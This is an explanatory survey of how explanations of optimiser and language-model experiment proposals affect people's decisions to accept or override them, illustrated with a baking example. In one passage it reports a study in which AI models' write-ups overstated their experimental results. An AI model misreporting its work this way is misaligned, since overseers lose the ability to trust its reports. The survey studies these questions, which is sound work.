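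Newer models do learn from the results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) revisited the question with a range of language models and found that all of them did worse when the researchers didn't tell them which earlier picks had succeeded. Rationales that cite past results are therefore more believable than they were in 2025, though this evidence, too, is about performance and not about any particular rationale.

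Ngo and colleagues found that words such as "exploration" and "stagnation" appeared mostly in justifications for exploratory formulas, and concluded that the justifications can help people understand the decisions. But a language model that picked formulas at random and then described each one correctly would show the same pattern. The researchers also altered the values in the prompt. Changes to any part of the summary affected the model's choice early in the search, but later it was mainly a new best result that did. This is the right kind of test, but they didn't compare the values that influenced the choice with the ones that the justifications mentioned.

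*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) similarly altered the stored experience of agents built on ten language models to test whether the agents use it. The same test would be useful for systems that reread their own comments, such as BORA. No study seems to have changed the factor named in the reason for a particular experiment and checked whether the language model still chooses that experiment.

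Giroux and colleagues avoid the problem by making the stated belief part of the calculation. Before the search, a language model writes down its beliefs in a restricted vocabulary, and a program converts them into a number π between 0 and 1 for every setting. The optimiser then multiplies each acquisition score by

1 − α + α × π

where α is the degree of trust in the beliefs. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that the beliefs give A a π of 1 and B a π of 0.9. A keeps its score of 74, B's falls from 76 to 72.2, and the optimiser proposes A. The baker can set α to zero, see the proposal change back to B, and know that the stated belief made the difference. The belief may still be wrong, and because it is fixed at the start, it can't reflect anything the search has found since.

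### When the language model chooses better than the person

The strongest evidence on whether models or people choose experiments better comes from AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

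*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports a less favourable result from the same month. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but already had information about the method. A system that chooses experiments well can therefore still misreport what they showed, so a person deciding whether to continue needs the measurements as well as the system's summary.

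As a language model gets better at choosing experiments, a vague doubt about its choice is less likely to be right. Suppose the baker objects to 60% of the proposals that are worse than the baker's own alternative and to 20% of those that are better. If 50 of 100 proposals are worse, the baker objects to 30 bad ones and 10 good ones, so three in four objections are right. If a better model makes only 10 bad proposals in 100, the baker objects to 6 bad ones and 18 good ones, so only one in four objections is right.

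A specific objection is more likely to be right. Suppose the baker objects only when the paper lining would scorch, which is true of 3 of the 10 bad proposals and 1 of the 90 good ones. These overrides are right three times out of four. The objections about the capacity of the solar panels and the jumping probabilities in the cancer model are of this kind. The baker will miss the other 7 bad proposals, but with such a good chooser, trying to catch them by instinct would do more harm than good.

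A fluent rationale helps only if it is more persuasive for good proposals than for bad ones. If it leads the baker to drop half of the vague objections, justified and unjustified alike, 3 justified and 9 unjustified ones remain, and the baker is still right one time in four. The baker makes fewer mistaken overrides, but telling the baker how often the language model is right could achieve that too. A rationale is more useful if it exposes an assumption that the baker can check, such as "this assumes the lining can take 220 °C".

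No user study seems to have tested whether a language model's reasons for choosing an experiment help people tell its good choices from its bad ones. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on changing one's mind, in which people without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

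## What is lost when an explanation is made simple enough to use

The reason a language model gives for its choice may have had no part in that choice. Shapley values, rules and effect plots are calculated from the optimiser's model, but as summaries short enough to read between two trials, they leave out most of the calculation. Whether the omissions matter depends on what the reader is deciding.

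### Three kinds of accuracy

An explanation can be accurate about the acquisition score, the surrogate, or the real objective. Strictly, fidelity means accuracy about the acquisition score, because that score determines the proposal. The correctness figures for TNTRules instead measured agreement with the surrogate. An explanation can agree perfectly with both the score and the surrogate and still be wrong about the real objective.

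Suppose a 50-minute bake would really score 75. The baker has tried it twice, but somebody left the oven door ajar both times and the cakes scored 38 and 42. The surrogate now predicts 40 for such bakes, with an uncertainty of only 2. A bar chart shows this prediction as 10 points below the average of 50. The chart matches the surrogate exactly, and it helps explain why the optimiser avoids long bakes, since their acquisition score is only 44 with k = 2. But the prediction is 35 points too low, and nobody could tell that from the small uncertainty.

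Conversely, an explanation can be true of cakes but wrong about why the optimiser proposed a setting. "Hot, short bakes keep the crumb moist" may be true, but the optimiser proposed setting B, the hot, short bake, because it had little data there.

Software can check whether an explanation matches the surrogate and the acquisition score, but finding the error about long bakes requires another bake or someone who remembers the open door. A baker who reads that long bakes are terrible may well object and then work out what went wrong.

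### What a short explanation leaves out

Parameters often matter in combination. When the baker compares B directly with the moderate setting A, the Shapley shares are −1 point for temperature and +3 for time. Someone who saw only these two numbers might keep B's short time and go back to A's temperature. That mixture scores 72, which is worse than both A (74) and B (76). Starting from A, changing only the time lowers the score by 2 points and changing only the temperature lowers it by 6, but changing both raises it by 2. The interaction adds 10 points, and the Shapley formula hides it from the reader by giving half to each parameter. Listing interactions separately would help with two parameters, but with 15 the list would have 105 pairs.

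An explanation of B alone doesn't show how close the runners-up were. If a setting 15 degrees cooler scores 75.9, a baker who is worried about the paper lining can switch to it and lose almost nothing in acquisition score. If the best cooler setting scores 60, switching loses much more. This gap may be the most useful number for someone deciding whether to override, and the optimiser can compute it easily.

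Simplified explanations also tend to leave out the baseline, so a reader may not know whether temperature's 13 points are measured against an average oven setting or against A.

The proposal also depends on luck and on the optimiser's own settings, such as k. Many optimisers look for the highest score by climbing from several random starting points. If every climb misses a higher peak of 77 in another corner, the optimiser proposes B, and B's Shapley values are the same as if it had really been the best. Repeating the search with new random starts and slightly different values of k would show how consistently the optimiser proposes B. This needs no further bakes, and a result such as "B came first in 11 of 20 repeats" is easy to understand.

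### Proofs against Shapley values

Some critics argue that Shapley values can mislead as well as leave out detail. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. They prove that Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones.

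One of their small classifiers can be restated as a baking example. With the oven's fan on, a cake rises only if the tin is uncovered. With the fan off, it rises only if the rack is low. A cake baked with the fan on, in a covered tin on a low rack, fails to rise. The fan and the cover guarantee this at any rack height, so the rack is irrelevant. If all eight combinations are equally likely, half of all cakes rise, and the Shapley formula divides the difference between 1/2 and this cake's 0 among the three features. The cover gets −3/8, the fan −1/4 and the rack +1/8. The rack receives credit because the formula also averages over bakes with the fan off, where a low rack helps.

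In other classifiers, Huang and Marques-Silva found irrelevant features that ranked well above relevant ones, and relevant features with a Shapley value of exactly zero. They also compared exact Shapley values with the output of SHAP, a popular program that approximates them, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Huang, 2023) concludes that Shapley values shouldn't be trusted as explanations if their ranking is provably inadequate.

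These results concern classifiers with yes-or-no features, where every combination of inputs is equally likely. An acquisition score, by contrast, is a number, and most parameters have continuous ranges. Almost any change to an oven setting changes the score slightly, so guaranteeing the exact score usually requires fixing every parameter, which makes them all count as relevant. The proof therefore has little bearing on most acquisition functions. But the problem with the rack can still arise wherever one parameter switches another off, as when a software option has no effect unless a second option is enabled.

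Defenders of Shapley values can reply that +1/8 correctly answers a different question, which is how much a low rack helps on average over every order in which the settings could become known. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a version of this reply, that some tools aim to rank features by importance rather than find those that guarantee a prediction. The reply is fair, but a baker with a flat cake wants to know what went wrong with that particular cake.

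In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a person can use the shares to predict what happens when a feature changes. Their results cover every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output (the efficiency axiom). It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, shares from such methods can be no better than random guessing for predicting, say, whether raising a feature would raise the output.

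An example with one parameter shows why. Suppose an oven's temperature can range from 150 to 250 °C, and the setting to be explained is the midpoint, 200 °C. One surrogate predicts the best cakes at 190 °C, and another is its mirror image, with the peak at 210 °C. Both predict the same result at 200 °C and have the same average over the range, so temperature gets the same share under both. But a slightly hotter oven would bake a worse cake according to the first surrogate and a better one according to the second.

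A baker who sees only the share can't tell which surrogate produced it. If the baker answers "hotter is better" 70% of the time, the baker will be right 70% of the time with the second surrogate and 30% with the first. The two success rates add up to 100% whatever rule the baker uses, so they average 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The theorem requires models that can represent enough functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, whose predictions are typically smooth, so the theorem as stated may not cover it. The mirror example still applies if the kernel depends only on the distance between settings. Moving every past test to its mirror-image temperature then also mirrors the predicted mean, the uncertainty and the acquisition score.

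The optimiser's proposal already has the highest score, so no change to it can raise the score. But the shares can't show how fast the score would fall in a cooler oven, or whether a hotter one would improve the predicted cake.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods can fail on average as well as in the worst case, both for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The shares were only meant to divide up a score, but people also use them to predict the effect of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

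They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. This suits an optimiser particularly well. To find out whether a cooler oven would be almost as worthwhile, the software can score B again with the temperature 10 degrees lower, which gives one exact number. The simplicity of a bar chart of shares can mislead the reader, because the chart divides up a score but looks like advice on what to change.

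### Numbers that describe the search

Bar charts also become impractical when an optimiser proposes many tests at once. *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization* (Nezami and Anahideh, 2026) gives the example of two robot hands that push objects towards a goal, where the optimiser picks 50 combinations of values for 14 parameters in each round. The paper proposes a set of metrics, called IEMSO, that work with any surrogate and acquisition function.

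The metrics fall into four groups. Some describe a single proposed test, for example by its average distance from all earlier tests. Others describe a batch of tests, for example by how much their settings differ. A third group describes the whole search, with metrics such as the speed of improvement and the variation in final results between runs. The last group uses Shapley values or similar methods to rank the parameters by their effect on the prediction, the uncertainty or the objective.

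Most of these are easy to compute and to read, but they can mislead. The coverage of a parameter is the gap between its highest and lowest tested values, divided by its allowed range. A baker who had tested only 150 and 250 °C would get the top mark of 1 without having tried anything in between. The batch metric that is meant to combine exploitation and exploration has a stranger problem. For each setting, it multiplies

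(r₁ − μ) × (r₂ − σ²)

where lower μ is better and r₁ and r₂ are fixed reference values larger than any expected μ and σ². By this formula, a setting with more uncertainty gets a lower mark, which is the opposite of rewarding exploration. The formula may simply have a sign missing.

Nezami and Anahideh use the metrics to explain why a batch version of the upper confidence bound beat a batch version of expected improvement on two problems. They credit the upper confidence bound's success on the robot task to the fact that it explored more as the search went on. On a mathematical test function, expected improvement explored more, and they blame its failure on that. Both accounts could be right, but if exploration can explain a win in one case and a loss in the other, nobody could have used the metrics beforehand to decide which method to trust.

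None of the metrics measures whether an explanation matches the computation that produced a proposal. Nezami and Anahideh also didn't show the metrics to any users, despite the paper's title. An engineer who learns that a proposed test is far from all the earlier ones knows that it's unusual, but still has to guess why the optimiser chose it.

### Simplifying the proposal instead

Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that a system can be made understandable by improving the explanation, simplifying the system itself, or both. An optimiser could therefore propose settings that need less explaining.

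*BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) does this for engineers who already have a working default configuration. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation tends to change many parameters at once, and often pushes those that hardly matter to the edge of their range. Someone then has to check every change for side effects that the objective doesn't measure.

BONSAI first finds the highest-scoring setting in the usual way. It then tries returning each changed parameter to its default and keeps the return that lowers the acquisition score least. It repeats this with the remaining changes until any further return would cost too much. The optimiser tests the simplified setting, and the result goes into the data as usual. The rule for "too much" is

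loss ≤ ρ × (score of the original proposal − best current score among settings already tested)

where the loss is the total drop in acquisition score and ρ is a fraction between 0 and 1.

Suppose A is the default because the oven's manual recommends it, though the baker hasn't tried it yet. The optimiser proposes B, this time with the cake on the top rack instead of the middle one. B scores 76, which is 5 points above the best score among the tested settings, 71. With ρ at 0.2, the value in the main experiments, BONSAI may give up 1 of those points.

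| Parameter returned to its default | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rack height | 75.7 | 0.3 |
| Temperature | 72 | 4 |
| Time | 68 | 8 |

BONSAI moves the cake back to the middle rack and keeps the proposed temperature and time, so the baker has one fewer change to consider. The table also gives a reason for keeping each remaining change, which is that undoing it would lower the acquisition score by several points. These reasons are accurate about the score but don't guarantee a good cake. Daulton and colleagues say that BONSAI doesn't explain why the objective changes, and suggest applying an explanation method to the simplified proposal.

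Undoing one change at a time can miss a simpler option. If ρ were 0.5, BONSAI could give up 2.5 points, which is still too little to undo either the temperature change or the time change alone. It would therefore never reach A, which undoes every change and scores only 2 points less than B. This limitation seems to matter little in practice. On seven small problems where the researchers could check every combination, the exhaustive and step-by-step methods gave the same first proposal 85.7% of the time and similar results overall.

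### What the simpler proposals cost

For the upper confidence bound, Daulton and colleagues prove that the total regret after T tests grows no faster than

γ√T + √γ × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T)

apart from a constant factor. Here γ measures how much T tests can reveal about the objective, and ρ₁ to ρ_T are the fractions allowed in each round. The first term is the usual bound for the upper confidence bound, and the second is the price of simplicity. If ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the round, the sum grows very slowly, and the average regret still goes to zero whenever the usual bound guarantees this.

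The main experiments used a version of expected improvement and kept ρ at 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. With a constant ρ, the second term grows at least in proportion to the number of tests. The actual loss may be much smaller, because the proposal's lead over the tested settings should shrink as the search converges.

The results are good. Daulton and colleagues ran 20 searches on each problem and checked whether each search found a setting with at least 80% of the best average improvement over the default that any method achieved. They compared BONSAI with πBO, the method that inspired CoExBO, which here used the default as its initial belief about the best setting:

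| Problem | Parameters | BONSAI successes | πBO successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network design | 26 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Optical display | 146 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Penalties in a model of DNA data | 180 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Mobile phone network | 30 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A weaker belief in the default might have helped πBO. On the optical display, BONSAI found excellent designs that changed fewer than 60 of the 146 parameters on average. It took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary Bayesian optimisation to choose each test, while earlier methods for finding simple settings took 7 to 35 times as long.

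On three of the eight main problems, BONSAI found better settings than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On one of the three, Daulton and colleagues showed that a surrogate fitted to BONSAI's tests was better at identifying the parameters that matter. Simplicity may therefore not harm the search when many parameters are irrelevant. But the surrogate could wrongly treat a parameter as unimportant. BONSAI would then keep returning it to its default, and the search would collect little evidence of the mistake.

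How complicated a setting appears depends on the default. If the default lies in the middle of every range, a good setting near the edges counts as complicated. BONSAI also ignores the size of a change, so one degree and a hundred degrees each count as one change. Nobody has yet reported whether people judge these proposals better. The test may be less valuable to the search, though ρ limits the loss in each round, but the reader gets a true account of the setting that the optimiser will test.

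### Ruling out unreasonable settings

Li and Adams took a stricter approach in 2020. They restricted the search to settings that people find reasonable, so its proposals should need little justification.

A fixed restriction may exclude the best setting. If the best reasonable cake scores 85 and an odd one would score 90, the search will fall at least 5 points short however long it runs. BONSAI can still propose an odd setting if its acquisition score is high enough, and CoExBO reduces the weight of the expert's preferences as the rounds go by, but a fixed restriction makes no exceptions and doesn't loosen over time. The loss is also hard to discover, because the search never tests the excluded settings.

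But a setting that everyone would refuse is of no use to the search. The restriction makes most sense where "unreasonable" refers to a physical limit, such as the temperature at which the lining scorches, and least where it just means unfamiliar. The baker, for example, thinks a hot, short bake is unreasonable but has hardly ever tried one. The whole loss in this approach is in the search's performance, and no equivalent of ρ limits it.

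### A small tree from a few tests

*Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (Rayegan and Menzies, 2025) simplifies the search as well as the explanation. Its program, EZR, chooses among possible configurations, usually of software, that must balance several goals such as speed and cost. The idea is that a decision tree built from 32 well-chosen examples takes up only part of a page, while one built from tens of thousands can run to many pages.

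EZR first combines the goals into one number, each configuration's distance from an imaginary one that is perfect on every goal. It then tests four random configurations. Before each later test, it divides the N results so far into the best √N and the rest, and a simple classifier estimates how many times more likely each untested configuration is to belong with the best than with the rest. EZR tests the configuration with the highest ratio. After 50 tests, or more for problems with many parameters and long lists, it fits a small tree to the results. The tree ranks a separate set of configurations, and EZR tests the top ten and recommends the best.

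The tree therefore explains the choice of the last ten tests, but the classifier chose most of the earlier ones. EZR has no bonus for uncertainty, so it never gives users a deliberately exploratory proposal like B. As a result, the search can miss rare good configurations outside the main cluster, as Rayegan and Menzies acknowledge.

On 46 of the 60 datasets tested, EZR's choice scored at least 90% as well as that of the best of five prediction models that had the results for all the training data. With only 50 tests each, EZR also did better than two established optimisers, SMAC and DEHB, on most of the datasets where the difference was statistically significant.

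Some of the failures were large. On one dataset with 16 parameters and about 65,000 configurations, EZR scored 53 and the best model scored 99, on a scale where 0 is the median configuration and 100 is the best. Zhou and colleagues would call this a mismatch between a simple model and a complex problem. Someone reading the small tree has no way of knowing that the problem was too complicated for it.

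The tree can also look more certain than it is. In an example about planning software projects, one project fell into a group that scored 55, while a neighbouring group that differed only in having more capable analysts scored 76. From this, Rayegan and Menzies suggest that hiring or training better analysts could improve the project significantly. But each group contained just two projects, far too few to support a hiring decision, and a tree fitted to existing results can't establish cause and effect by itself.

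One of their tests deserves wider use because it checks an explanation against real results without needing users. They gave a separate prediction model only the parameters that EZR ranked most important, then looked at how good a configuration it could find. This often worked well. On one dataset, however, EZR kept just one of 11 parameters, and the model scored 41, compared with 97 when it had all 11. Other ranking methods, also limited to one parameter, reached about 60.

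EZR's search gives up exploration, and the tree it gives the reader may rest on two examples per branch. It can still be a good choice for a team that would otherwise never change its default settings. Rayegan and Menzies recommend EZR to people who need a good-enough configuration quickly, and more thorough optimisers for high-stakes work such as healthcare or finance.

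## Whether explanations lead to better decisions to accept or override

A short, accurate explanation doesn't help the baker if it leads to wrong decisions. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to count correct decisions, which takes more work than counting accepted proposals.

### Counting correct decisions

Suppose an optimiser makes 100 proposals, and 80 of them are better for the search than the baker's own alternative. The baker is right to accept those 80 and to override the other 20. The numbers here are invented:

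| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Bad proposals accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| All proposals accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

The explanations raise acceptance from 80 to 96, but the number of correct decisions stays at 80 because they prevent eight mistaken overrides and eight justified ones. A developer who measured only acceptance would report a success, and so might one who measured trust, which rose slightly in the egg study. The baker could also have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything unread. Raees and Papangelis likewise note that people who merely comply with an accurate system will perform well, but their reliance isn't appropriate.

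The baker has also become worse at telling good proposals from bad ones. Without explanations, the baker accepts 87.5% of the good proposals and 50% of the bad ones. With explanations, the baker accepts 97.5% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. A useful explanation would widen the gap between these two rates. If the baker accepted 78 good proposals and only 6 bad ones, the number of acceptances would rise by 4, to 84, but the number of correct decisions would rise to 92.

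Some mistakes also waste more time than others. If accepting a bad proposal wastes three hours and overriding a good one wastes one, the baker loses 40 hours without explanations and 56 with them. If the two times are swapped, the same explanations reduce the loss from 40 hours to 24.

### Evidence from other kinds of AI advice

No study seems to have filled in this table for people judging an optimiser's live proposals. The strongest evidence comes from other tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or reading medical images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two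 averages divided by the standard deviation:

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

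On average, AI advice improved people's decisions, but leaving the decision to the person or the AI, whichever was better alone, would have improved them more. One set of experiments used the same screen design and equally accurate AI advice for two tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

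Experiments in which the AI explained its advice did not have significantly better or worse results than those in which it didn't, and the same was true of showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to give both topics less attention. That goes a little far, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and some explanations could have helped while others did harm, leaving no clear difference on average. Still, anyone who claims that an explanation improves decisions now needs to provide evidence.

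People can also do better than the optimiser early in a search and worse later. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a contest between 50 expert chemists and 50 runs of a Bayesian optimiser to raise the yield of the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher in the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser's average was higher. Within 50 experiments the optimiser had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists ever did. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds for searches, overrides are most likely to help in the first few tests, so an explanation that makes people more willing to override might be useful then but harmful later.

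### What reduces over-reliance

Some experiments have found a pattern similar to the one in the invented table. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves.

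The same review describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when people reject more advice overall, both good and bad. If the baker accepted 60 good proposals and 5 bad ones, over-reliance would be half what it was without explanations, but correct decisions would drop from 80 to 75. In some conditions, people also became more confident after deciding badly.

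Automation bias often means checking less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse. In another, people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. Some people have the opposite problem and keep rejecting good advice however well the system explains it.

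*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that tell them more about the AI, such as explanations and levels of certainty. A simple remedy of the first kind would be to have the baker write down an alternative before seeing the proposal. This might limit the anchoring seen among labellers, and it would give researchers the alternative they need for the table above.

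In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance, but text and visual explanations did not. The meta-analysis found no such benefit on average, so the effect may depend on how well the displayed confidence reflects the AI's real accuracy.

An explanation may also help by making the advice easier to check. If the baker sees a list of the past bakes that most affected the prediction, they may notice the two 50-minute bakes and remember that the oven door was ajar. They have no similar way to check that temperature contributed 13 points to a score. The evidence that easier checking helps is limited. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a group whose members copy one another's habits. Over-reliance stayed under control when checking was both easy and visible to others, but making it easier was not enough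 by itself, because members still copied colleagues who didn't check. This result comes from a simulation, not a study of real people, but it suggests that a lab should record who checked a proposal, and how, where everyone can see it.

The timing of explanations may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely, and proposes showing supportive explanations when a user's trust is low. This might be just after an exploratory bake has gone badly, when the baker is most tempted to refuse the next one.

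### Why a search is different

In these experiments, the outcome showed whether the advice was good. In an optimiser's search, an exploratory test can give a poor result and still have been the right choice, so several of the findings might not hold there, or could even reverse.

Confidence is the clearest case. A doctor has good reason to be wary of a diagnosis that the AI marks as uncertain, but an optimiser may propose B because its prediction there is uncertain. A baker who has learned from other software to distrust uncertain advice would override exploratory proposals, and showing the uncertainty more prominently would make this worse.

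People also learn when to trust an adviser by seeing how its advice turns out. The correct answer to a quiz question shows whether the advice was good, but a baker who sees a poor score from an exploratory bake learns to avoid exploration, even if the bake was worth trying. CoExBO's feedback has the same effect.

Decisions in a search also depend on earlier ones. Accepting B changes the surrogate and therefore every later proposal, so nobody can judge 100 decisions individually from a single search. Filling in the table would require simulating the rest of the search many times for each decision, as suggested for the egg experiment. If the best cake averages 84 after B and 82 after the alternative, accepting B was correct regardless of B's own score.

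The findings about checking probably carry over better to a search. Nobody can check in advance whether B will make a good cake, but the baker can check whether the oven reaches B's temperature or whether an earlier reading was faulty. Help with those checks should lead to better overrides here for the same reason as elsewhere.

### Steering with false answers

People can also steer an optimiser without rejecting any of its proposals. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020), 21 participants helped an optimiser find the highest point of a curve. In each round, the optimiser used the upper confidence bound to choose a horizontal position, and the participant gave a height for the curve there. Participants could see the whole curve, along with the surrogate's predicted mean and uncertainty band, and could give any answer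 they liked. Their score was the true height of the best point tested so far, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Each participant completed 10 searches of 10 rounds and then 20 searches of 5 rounds. Participants scored significantly higher (p < 0.001) than the same optimiser did when it started from the same point and received honest answers, and their scores rose faster (p = 0.03). Only two participants did worse than the optimiser. One hadn't understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see how the system would react.

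The others did better by exaggerating. If the peak was on the left and the optimiser queried a point on the left-hand slope, an inflated answer made that side look promising, so the optimiser ran its next tests there. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers were off by an average of 19.7 points. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best. People who knew about Gaussian processes didn't score significantly higher overall, but they reached their scores in fewer rounds.

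These participants could see the answer, which a baker or a chemist can't. If the rules had let them choose a setting, one override would have ended each search. The study shows that people can learn to control an optimiser, but gives little evidence about whether they can judge its proposals. The finding most relevant to explanation is from a small pilot, where people were much less able to steer the optimiser when the screen didn't show the surrogate's mean and band. Colella and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no figures, so it is a promising hint that seeing the surrogate helps people predict what the optimiser will do next.

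The method depends on the surrogate's assumption that each result is the true value plus random noise that averages out to zero. False answers break this assumption because a deliberate exaggeration doesn't average out. Suppose B scores 61, but the baker remembers from an old oven that slightly cooler short bakes are excellent. An honest report would lower the optimiser's score for B to 63 and send the search elsewhere. So the baker reports 80, B's score becomes about 82, and the optimiser keeps searching in the corner.

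The trick may work, but the false 80 remains in the data. Shapley values and effect plots calculated from that surrogate would make hot, short bakes look superb to the next baker, and the optimiser might recommend B at the end. Colella's participants did not have this problem, because their score used the true heights. A better system would let the baker record a belief about cooler bakes separately from the measured score.

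### Choosing from alternatives

Overrides let people steer the optimiser without falsifying results, and people ask to be able to steer it. In the optimiser-led group that Chan and colleagues interviewed, six designers wanted to express their own ideas to the optimiser, especially when they disagreed with a design. One said it "felt like working for the AI".

In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024), the optimiser gives an expert a short list of settings. It first finds the setting with the highest acquisition score, then looks for alternatives that also score well but differ from that setting and from each other. The expert sees each one's predicted mean, uncertainty and acquisition score, and picks one to test.

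Six postgraduates in chemical engineering used the method for 32 rounds on two simulated tasks, designing a coiled reactor and controlling light and nitrogen for pigment-producing bacteria. On both tasks, they did better on average than 32 runs of ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Their lead on the reactor task shrank as the search went on. On the bacteria task, much of the gain came before the first choice, because participants could select up to eight starting settings and sensibly began with constant or steadily changing schedules.

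It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from good choices. When Savage and del Rio Chanona replaced the expert with a program that picked from the list at random, the program often matched or beat the ordinary optimiser, particularly on noisy problems. Random picks add exploration, which may account for the whole benefit in some searches. The human experiment had no random chooser for comparison. On two-parameter problems without noise, however, a simulated expert had to pick the best option deliberately 75% of the time to beat the ordinary optimiser, so poor choices can also make results worse.

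In one printed screenshot, all four options have the same acquisition score to three decimal places, and three of them also have identical means and uncertainties, so the surrogate had almost no basis for preferring one. A tie like this is a good time to ask a person, since a wrong choice loses nothing by the optimiser's own estimate, but an explanation of the scores would not help that person choose.

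The participants soon wanted to do more than choose between the options. One wanted to reject them all, which the method could allow but the experiment did not. Another picked a setting they expected to be poor, to "stop it getting recommended". Colella's participants also behaved strategically, but this approach uses only one test and leaves the data accurate.

### Rejecting a proposal, with two guarantees

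The most carefully protected design comes from Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*. Their program, COBOL, asks the expert only to accept or reject a setting. It learns from the answers where the expert is likely to say no, and uses this to find an expert-guided candidate alongside the standard one. Before it shows the expert-guided candidate to anyone, the program checks two conditions. Rewritten for an objective to maximise, they are:

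μ(c) + kσ(c) ≥ the highest value of μ(x) − kσ(x) over all settings x

σ(s) ≤ η × σ(c)

Here c is the expert-guided candidate, s is the standard one, and η sets the initial trust in the expert. The experiments used η = 3. The first condition requires the optimistic estimate for c to be at least as high as the best pessimistic estimate anywhere. The second prevents the expert from keeping the search on settings where the surrogate's predictions already have little uncertainty.

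Suppose the baker's past answers favour the moderate setting A, while the standard candidate is B. With k = 2, A's optimistic score is 74. If the best pessimistic score is A's own, 66, A meets the first condition. B's uncertainty is 6 and A's is 2, so A just meets the second. The program asks the baker about A and tests it if the baker accepts. If the baker rejects it, the program learns from the answer and looks for another candidate without using a test. If A's uncertainty were 1, A would fail the second condition, and the program would test B without asking.

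Xu and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold with high probability, assuming that the objective and the expert's beliefs are reasonably smooth and the beliefs don't change. Under the no-harm guarantee, total regret over n tests grows no faster than γ√n, up to a constant factor, where γ again measures how much the tests can reveal. This is the usual rate for the upper confidence bound, and it holds even if the expert gives the worst possible advice, though bad advice can make the constant larger by a factor of (2 + η)/4, or 1.25 with η = 3. CoExBO's version of this guarantee depends on a fixed schedule that fades the expert's influence, whereas COBOL's checks depend on the data, so good advice can still influence the choice of test in round 40.

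Under the handover guarantee, the share of rounds in which the program needs the expert shrinks to zero, but the proof offers little reassurance about a short search. For a common kernel, the bound on the number of questions grows as (log T)³⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, where T is the number of rounds and d the number of parameters. With three parameters and 100 rounds, the bound is about 90 million questions before any constant factor. The simulations are more encouraging, because the number of questions levelled off within 200 rounds.

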